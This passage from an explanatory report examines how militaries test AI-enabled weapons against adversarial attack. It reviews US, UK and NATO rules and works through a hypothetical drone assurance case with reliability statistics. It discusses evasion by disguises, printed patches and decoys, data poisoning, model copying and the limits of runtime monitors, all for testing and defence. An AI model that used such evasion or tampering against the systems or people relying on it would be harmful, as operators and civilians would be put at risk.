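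The list of AI attacks that testers have to consider includes poisoning and attempts to copy the model, but not evasion, and a disguise worn in front of a camera is not a computer attack. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, also relies on cyber defences to keep enemies away from a model's data and to stop them from querying it. Those defences make it harder to compute a patch, but they would not have hindered the Marines. Finding out whether simple disguises fool a system therefore depends mostly on the live-fire rule in Manual 5000.101 and on testers thinking to try them.

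### Guidebooks and checklists

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published in February, is advice for government test teams. It describes traditional comprehensive testing as "no longer feasible" for many AI components, because their outputs are unpredictable and can change with a small change in the input. It warns that testers can't easily generalise from particular tests to a decision about buying a system. Slides on the guidebook from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, add that these difficulties will change the cost and schedule of tests.

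One of the guidebook's remedies is formal methods, which supplement physical tests with mathematical proofs. Such proofs have limits for image classifiers, so they will probably be of only modest use for the model itself. They may be more useful for the conventional software around it, such as the code that determines when a weapon may fire.

The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) recommends methods including adversarial testing and runtime assurance, in which separate software monitors a system in use and can switch it to a safer mode. A monitor can stop a drone from leaving its permitted area, but it is less likely to detect that the drone has mistaken a decoy for a tank unless it has its own means of recognising tanks.

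Programmes can also use a checklist from Tradewind AI, which hosts the toolkit that Manual 5000.101 links to. The checklist includes questions about whether anyone has tested the system against adversarial attacks and poisoned data, and it recommends red teams "if applicable". Programmes can start with free collections of attack software, including one from IBM, which are listed on slides in *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) from CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office. These collections do not replace attacks designed for the system under test.

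### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, requires programmes that develop autonomous weapons to test them realistically, to ensure that they work as expected against adaptive adversaries who take realistic and practicable countermeasures. No other American policy states this requirement as clearly. The directive also requires senior officials to approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy defence secretary can waive that review when there is an urgent military need.

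The wording leaves unclear which countermeasures count as practicable. Tyres on a bomber surely do, and a computed patch probably does if the enemy can get a similar detector to practise on. A digital signature hidden in the last digits of an image probably does not, unless the enemy can get access to the computer. The directive also does not specify how many times the enemy may adapt during the test. That number could decide whether a weapon passes. The patched KataGo, for example, would have passed a test against the old attacker but failed one against the new attacker.

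The directive's reach depends on which weapons count as autonomous. Tan (July 2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the Pentagon's definitions because people could not agree on what the term means. To avoid such disputes, the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) recommends in *Safe and Effective* (2025) identifying the systems that need special tests by the features that make them hard to test, instead of by a general definition of AI or autonomy.

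| American text | Status | What testers have to do about attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Manual 5000.101 | Binding | Include evasion, poisoning and other attacks on AI in live-fire tests |
| Manual 5000.99 | Binding | Represent the enemy's likely and dangerous actions, and consider attacks on AI |
| Manual 5000.103 | Binding | Consider poisoning and model copying in cyber tests |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding | Test autonomous weapons against adaptive adversaries |
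| February 2025 guidebook | Advice | Join development early and supplement tests with proofs |
| September 2025 guidebook | Advice | Use adversarial testing among other methods |

### British and allied texts

Britain's main text is JSP 936, on dependable AI, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Its first part is a directive that defence staff must follow. JSP 936 puts into practice principles from 2022, one of which requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. Robustness and security clearly apply to hostile inputs, but the principle does not specify how hard testers should attack a system.

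NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use also call for testing the safety, security and robustness of AI within its intended uses and throughout its life, including through established NATO or national certification procedures. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of countries have endorsed, requires less. It calls for appropriate and rigorous testing, but it is not legally binding and does not list attacks for testers to try, so a country could meet it with a good test on sampled inputs.

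The American live-fire rule is more specific than any of these principles. A rule that names evasion gives testers something to cite when a programme manager wants to skip testing for it. But more specific rules do not necessarily produce better tests, since a small army with a clever red team and no manual could learn more than a large one that ran a standard attack to complete a checklist.

### People and places to run the tests

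The services' own test agencies run most operational tests. DOT&E approves the test plans for the most important programmes, reports independently on the results, and decides whether those programmes may depart from the manuals. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He argued that it duplicated other offices' work and slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected the cuts to save about $300 million a year.

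The staff cut does not change the manuals, but it leaves fewer people to notice when a programme interprets them loosely. Reviewers of a test plan need to judge the quality of an evasion attack, which takes more expertise than checking that the plan contains one. The office's report for fiscal year 2025 still criticised the lack of variety in the countermeasures used in missile defence tests, but criticising a well-known programme with decades of records takes less new work than examining dozens of new AI systems.

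The Pentagon has also moved responsibility for AI. According to Manual 5000.103, by February 2026 its chief AI officer reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees developmental testing. This could bring testers into projects earlier, as the guidebooks recommend. It also puts more of the guidance on testing AI under an official whose job includes getting new technology built, which makes an independent test office more valuable.

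A lack of suitable test ranges also limits testing. According to Inside Defense, a 2023 report from the test office found that no national test range was ready to test full autonomous or AI systems realistically. The Pentagon turned to portable test kits instead.

CNAS recommended in March 2025 that the Pentagon provide shared, validated simulation tools, possibly including models of enemy threats, so that programmes need not each build their own. It also called for guidance that turns broad principles into quantities testers can measure, and for contracts that identify which parts of a system use AI. Otherwise, testers may not know there is a model to attack. Shared threat models would save money, but if every programme tested against the same simulated enemy, developers could learn to beat only that enemy. A red team free to depart from the simulation would reduce this risk.

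### The case for faster approval

Hegseth's main argument is that delay also costs lives. In September 2026 he signed a memorandum on weapons and sensors that defend against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it tells commanders to weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using a system. If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials should grant interim approval while the paperwork continues. They must also use test results that another service has already obtained. (Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports.)

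The argument is strongest for a base that drones are already attacking. Suppose it faces ten drone attacks a month for 15 months, and a new system would stop 60 per cent of them. The system may have a weakness. If so, the enemy would discover it after three months, and the system's success rate would fall to 10 per cent. A red team would also need three months to find and repair the weakness. The table gives the number of attacks stopped.

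| Choice | No weakness | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use at once, without an attack test | 90 | 30 |
| Test and repair first, then use | 72 | 72 |
| Use at once, test and repair meanwhile | 90 | 90 |

Testing first results in 18 fewer interceptions if the system is sound and 42 more if it has a weakness, so it is better than not testing if the probability of a weakness is above 30 per cent. But using the system while the red team works is better than either option, which supports Hegseth's case for interim approvals.

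That conclusion assumes that the army will carry out the test and the repair after it has the system, when there is less pressure to do so, and that a failure will mean nothing worse than a missed drone. If the system might shoot down a friendly aircraft, or if soldiers would abandon other defences because they trusted it, early use could do more harm than waiting. The example also fits software better than missiles. An army can send a new model to its sensors by data link, but it may have to recall thousands of missiles from storage to repair them.

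Under the memorandum, a service may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Reusing another service's results is sensible when the facts stay the same, such as whether a battery is safe to transport. Results from attack tests go out of date faster because an enemy can adopt a new disguise while the system stays the same. If officials applied similar reasoning to attack tests and counted only changes to the system, they would miss the new disguise.

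Jack Shanahan, a retired general, was the Pentagon's first AI chief. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he warns that competition with China could lead the Pentagon to test too little, and that systems would then fail in battle because "the adversary always gets a vote". He and Hegseth both want useful weapons before a rival gets them. They disagree about how many of the faults that testing would find are serious enough to justify the wait, and nobody has published a count of such faults.

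Some attack tests cause little delay; Root's game with the Marines took one day. A programme could run a similar trial before granting interim approval, and leave the months of computed attacks and expert red-teaming until after the system is in use. CNAS also recommends revising test safety rules for uncrewed vehicles, since a crash endangers fewer people, which could speed up outdoor trials. Testing a system while troops use it requires a red team that stays with the programme for years, and independent officials who can order a repair when the team defeats the system.

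## An acceptance argument that joins sampled tests and attack tests

The Pentagon's manuals call for both sampled tests and attacks, but they leave each buyer to decide what the two sets of results mean together. An assurance argument records that decision. It lists what must be true of a system before anyone uses it, along with the evidence for each claim, why the evidence supports it, and on what assumptions. According to *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013), nuclear plants, railways, offshore oil platforms and military systems already need such documents, which engineers call safety cases.

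The explanation of why the evidence supports the claim is usually the weak part. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, warn that claims and evidence without a sound argument between them give only the appearance of assurance. The paper covers AI agents for military headquarters and excludes ordinary classifiers, but the warning applies to both. A buyer whose system passed 299 trials without a failure still has to explain why those results are evidence of how it will perform in battle.

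### A drone and four claims

In a hypothetical example, a drone photographs roads behind enemy lines. A learned model marks armoured vehicles in the pictures, and an operator looks at each report before anyone fires. One trial is one pass over one site, however many pictures the drone takes. The model fails a trial if it misses an armoured vehicle or reports one that isn't there.

Testers drew 299 passes from the operational profile, and the model made no mistakes. A red team then interfered with another 59 passes, choosing each time at random from six methods: netting, branches, tyres, printed sheets, inflatable decoys and painted silhouettes. The model made no mistakes there either.

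The buyer could now write a single claim that the drone works. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) starts with a claim almost as broad, that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks "while operating within its defined scope". It then divides this into smaller claims, but keeps the evidence on safety, security and performance in one argument. Otherwise, each office may approve a system with a weakness that none of them looked for. For example, a safety board might check a robot's mechanical parts without realising that a printed patch could make it move dangerously. The proposal, from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, is not policy and sets no pass marks.

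The drone needs at least four smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is right on at least 99 per cent of ordinary passes | 299 passes without a failure | The test sites resemble the places where the drone will fly | More failures in service than a 1 per cent rate can explain |
| It is right on at least 95 per cent of passes attacked with the six methods | 59 attacked passes without a failure | The enemy uses the methods no better than the red team did | A disguise or decoy that works repeatedly |
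| Nobody has tampered with the training data or the model | Records of data and training, and a digital fingerprint of the tested file | No insider has falsified the records | A file that does not match, or missed vehicles that share an odd marking |
| The unit will notice a new attack within ten days | Drills in which a red team uses an unannounced disguise in the field | The unit learns the truth about enough passes | An attack that goes unnoticed for longer |

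The argument needs separate claims for ordinary passes and attacked passes, because "robustness" can refer to either. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method from the University of York for arguing that a learned component is safe. They require claims about performance and robustness, and a final test on data that the developers have never seen. But they use "robustness" to mean coping with conditions such as flooded roads and failing sensors, and they mention adversaries only in passing, as one possible source of bad inputs. A drone could meet such a requirement by finding tanks in rain and at dusk, and still miss one under a printed sheet. Hawkins and colleagues also note that a proof covering tiny pixel changes, such as a robustness certificate, "does little to inform the user" about rain.

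The claims about tampering and new attacks come from security engineering. Bloomfield and colleagues took an outline safety case for a device such as an infusion pump and asked what would have to change if someone might attack the device. They added a threat model that described the attackers' nature and resources. The outline already had separate claims that the device was currently adequate and that it would stay adequate. The second claim now had to cover malicious events and attackers who improve. They also highlighted the claim that the supplier delivers a device equivalent to the one that evaluators tested. For the drone, the fingerprint of the tested file supports that claim.

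A real argument would be much longer than this table. The York method alone produces 34 pieces of safety evidence for one learned component, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to emergency braking for pedestrians.

### Looking for what would defeat the argument

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want the people who write an argument to search for reasons to doubt it, called defeaters. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a tank that the model keeps missing. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence does not establish the claim, though the claim may still be true.

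Their worked example is a reliability claim based on random tests, like the one for ordinary passes. They note that almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if nobody counts the failures. The evidence must therefore be a run of successes, with no failures outside that run. Suppose the drone's supplier has a model that is exactly 99 per cent reliable. If he runs the series of 299 passes 14 times, he has about an even chance of getting at least one series without a failure to show the buyer. The buyer therefore needs a record of every series, including any the supplier abandoned.

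The attacked passes have a different gap, because the 59 passes were split among six methods. Each method got about ten, and ten passes without a failure support a claim of only 74 per cent. The model could be weak against netting and still have passed, and an enemy who found this out would use only netting. To claim 95 per cent against each method, the red team would need 59 passes for each, or 354 in all.

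Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how well a piece of evidence $e$ distinguishes a claim $c$ from its opposite. They describe a measure that compares the probability of seeing the evidence in each case:

$$\frac{P(e\mid c)-P(e\mid \text{not } c)}{P(e\mid c)+P(e\mid \text{not } c)}$$

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence and close to 0 for evidence that would probably turn up whether or not the claim is true. Suppose the claim is that no cheap disguise defeats the drone. If the claim is true, a red team looking for such a disguise is certain to fail. If the claim is false and the team finds half of all such weaknesses, it still fails half the time, so the measure is (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or 0.33. If the team finds 99 in 100, the measure is 0.98. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer grades such as low, medium and high to exact values.

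They also suggest a countercase, in which a different team argues that the system will fail. That team needs only one strong objection, just as an attacker needs only one weakness. A countercase costs far less than test flights, so a buyer could commission one early and use it to decide which methods go on the red team's list.

The claim about noticing new attacks is probably the easiest to defeat. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers a similar claim, that monitoring detects every new cyberattack within a day, and assumes for its example that only a minor doubt remains. A drone unit should not make the same assumption, because it learns of a missed tank only if another sensor, a captured vehicle or soldiers on the ground reveal it.

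### What the two tests are worth together

The bound for ordinary passes and the bound for attacked passes each hold at 95 per cent confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby give a cautious rule for combining claims, in which the doubt about a conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the claims that support it. Here 5 per cent and 5 per cent make 10, so both bounds hold together at 90 per cent confidence or more, even if the tests are not independent. (A buyer who rejects any model with a single failure runs a smaller risk. A model that falls short on either claim has at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through the test of that claim.)

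The claims about tampering and detection have no comparable figures. A buyer could invent some, such as 10 per cent doubt for each claim, but these would be personal judgements rather than properties of a test. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in a whole argument and got implausible results from all of them. It is safer to state these two claims in words, next to the evidence for them.

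If the enemy interferes with a share $s$ of passes, the overall reliability is

$$R = (1-s)\,R_{\text{ordinary}} + s\,R_{\text{attacked}}$$

With 30 per cent of passes under attack, the two bounds give an overall figure of $0.7\times 0.99 + 0.3\times 0.95$, or 0.978. If the enemy finds a new disguise that cuts reliability under attack to 0.5, the overall figure falls to 0.843, and if the enemy uses the disguise on every pass, it falls to 0.5. The table gives the overall figure for other combinations, with ordinary passes always at 99 per cent.

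| Share of passes attacked | 95 per cent reliable under attack | 50 per cent | 0 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 98.6 per cent | 94.1 per cent | 89.1 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 97.8 per cent | 84.3 per cent | 69.3 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 95.0 per cent | 50.0 per cent | 0 per cent |

The enemy sets both the share and the reliability under attack, and he will probably raise the share once he has a disguise that works. Raising the share from 10 to 100 per cent lowers the drone's reliability by only 3.6 points when his methods hardly work, but by 44 points when a disguise works half the time.

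### Three rules for deciding

Suppose the buyer has to choose between two models. Model A is right on 99 per cent of ordinary passes and 60 per cent of attacked ones. Model B's figures are 96 and 90 per cent.

A weighted average favours Model A if the enemy interferes with fewer than about 9 per cent of passes, and Model B if he interferes with more. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* combines evidence similarly. Its method estimates how often a classifier errs on small changes around each input, then weights the results by the operational profile to get one probability of error. This is reasonable for blur and noise, but it treats the changes as random, while an enemy would pick the worst one.

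When results are averaged, a good score on ordinary inputs can hide a very poor score under attack. A buyer might require 90 per cent accuracy overall and expect the enemy to interfere with one pass in ten. A model that is right on 99 per cent of ordinary passes could then fail on 91 per cent of the attacked ones and still qualify. Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying too much on one measure can produce systems that meet the acceptance criteria but behave in unintended ways. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which summarises Assurance 2.0, likewise says that confidence "cannot be reduced to a single attribute or measurement".

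An average based on one assumed share does not justify accepting a model, because the enemy can change that share the following week. There is still good reason to calculate the average for several shares and use it to plan how many drones to send. As defenders of averaging can argue, every purchase implies some weighting, and other people can at least challenge a weighting that the buyer has written down.

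Separate minimum scores prevent this trade. With minimums of 95 per cent for ordinary passes and 80 per cent for attacked ones, Model B qualifies and Model A does not. But the minimums are somewhat arbitrary. If the buyer had required 97 per cent on ordinary passes, he would have rejected both models, and the troops might have had no drone. Strict tests also reject good models. A model that is right on 99.9 per cent of ordinary passes and 99.5 per cent of attacked ones has only a 55 per cent chance of completing all 358 passes without a failure.

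The buyer can deal with much of this. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that acceptance criteria can come from comparison with an existing system, so he could set the thresholds at whatever the present drone achieves. If he decides beforehand to allow one failure in each test, he needs 473 ordinary passes and 93 attacked ones for the same bounds, and the good model's chance of passing rises to about 85 per cent. He can also keep some attack methods secret from the supplier, as Manual 5000.101 provides for test data.

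Planning for the worst case means assuming that the enemy will attack every pass with the best method available to him. No test gives a lower limit on reliability against an untried method, so a strict planner would have to assume near-zero reliability for both models and buy neither. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, however, argues that proof against extreme cases is neither necessary nor realistically achievable, since every practical application accepts some risk. Infantry may well be better off with a drone that an enemy can sometimes fool than with no drone.

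This objection shows that the buyer can't demand good performance in the worst case, but the buyer can still ask what would happen then and limit the harm. If the model misses every tank, the unit is no worse off than without the drone, provided it has kept its other lookouts. If the enemy makes the model mistake a bus for a tank, and someone fires without looking at the picture, the passengers may die. Requiring the operator to check the picture makes that less likely, and is worthwhile even if nobody can estimate the probability of an attack. A good decoy may still fool the operator too.

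Separate pass marks are the best of the three rules for deciding whether to accept the drone, because a strong result on one claim cannot hide a weak result on another. The worst case is more useful for deciding how the unit may use the drone afterwards.

### Expiry dates and re-tests

A sound acceptance argument may become wrong within months. Richard and colleagues use the term "evidence currency" for the usual assumption that a passed test remains valid until someone formally changes the system. They doubt this assumption for AI agents, which accumulate memory as they work. The drone's evidence instead goes out of date because the enemy changes while the model stays the same. Bloomfield and colleagues warned in 2013 that installed equipment might have a shorter life than planned as attackers improve.

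Kapusta and colleagues would reassess a system at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever someone identifies an unanticipated risk. How much testing has to be repeated depends on what has changed.

| Event | Evidence that lapses | What the army does |
|---|---|---|
| A new disguise or decoy appears | The result for attacked passes | Flies 59 passes against the new method |
| The unit moves to new terrain, or the season changes | Both test results | Flies all 358 passes in the new conditions |
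| The supplier retrains the model | Both test results, the training records and the fingerprint | Flies all 358 passes and checks the new data |
| A drone's file does not match the tested one | All the evidence for that drone | Grounds it until someone explains the difference |

At 20 passes a day, 59 passes take three days and 358 take 18 days. If the model fails against the new disguise, the supplier will probably have to retrain it, and testing will then take 18 days instead of three. Richard and colleagues mention plans that authorise a limited range of changes in advance, which could save time on minor updates but would be risky for retraining.

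Events like these trigger a re-test only if someone notices them, so the argument also needs an expiry date. If new attacks arrive at random, once every 90 days on average, the chance that at least one has arrived after $t$ days is

$$1-\exp(-t/90)$$

This reaches 20 per cent on day 20. A buyer who accepts that much risk would renew the result for attacked passes every 20 days, while the result for ordinary passes could last until the season changes. The 90 days is an assumption, which an army could replace with the decline it has measured in similar weapons, as Ukraine has for Excalibur, or with the time its red team needs to find each new attack.

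The unit also needs a numerical rule for deciding when failures in service are too frequent. Suppose it checks the model's results on ten passes a day against the truth, and orders a re-test if the model was wrong on five or more of the 50 passes in a five-day period. If overall accuracy stayed at the original 97.8 per cent, chance alone would trigger a re-test in about one in 200 periods. If a new disguise cut accuracy to 84.3 per cent, the rule would have a 91 per cent chance of triggering a re-test in the first full period. An attack may begin just after a period has started, so detection can take almost ten days. The unit must choose the passes without regard to what the model reported, because checking only reported tanks would not reveal disguised tanks that the model had missed.

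Richard and colleagues also want a named person to be responsible for the doubts that testing cannot remove. For the drone, that person should be an officer who can suspend its use, and preferably not the manager who has to deliver it on time.

### Limits on use

Limits on use keep the drone within the conditions that the evidence covers. If all the test passes took place in daylight below 500 metres, the claims apply only to those conditions. Software can enforce some of these limits. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark for its pedestrian detector. The drone could check light and height in the same way, but it cannot measure whether the enemy has changed his disguises, so for that limit the unit has to rely on rules for its own conduct.

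The most important of these concerns an empty screen. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a tank is on a certain road, and that the model never raises a false alarm. If it misses 1 per cent of tanks and reports nothing, the chance that a tank is there falls to

$$\frac{0.3\times 0.01}{0.3\times 0.01+0.7} \approx 0.004$$

or 0.4 per cent, and a commander might reasonably send lorries down the road. If a new disguise makes the model miss half of all tanks, the same empty screen leaves an 18 per cent chance of meeting one.

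*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) recommends that designers specify fallback behaviour in advance and make it cautious by default. A unit that suspects a new disguise can follow this advice without grounding its whole drone fleet. Until the re-test is finished, the operator can keep checking the tanks that the model reports, and the commander can send scouts down any road that appears empty.
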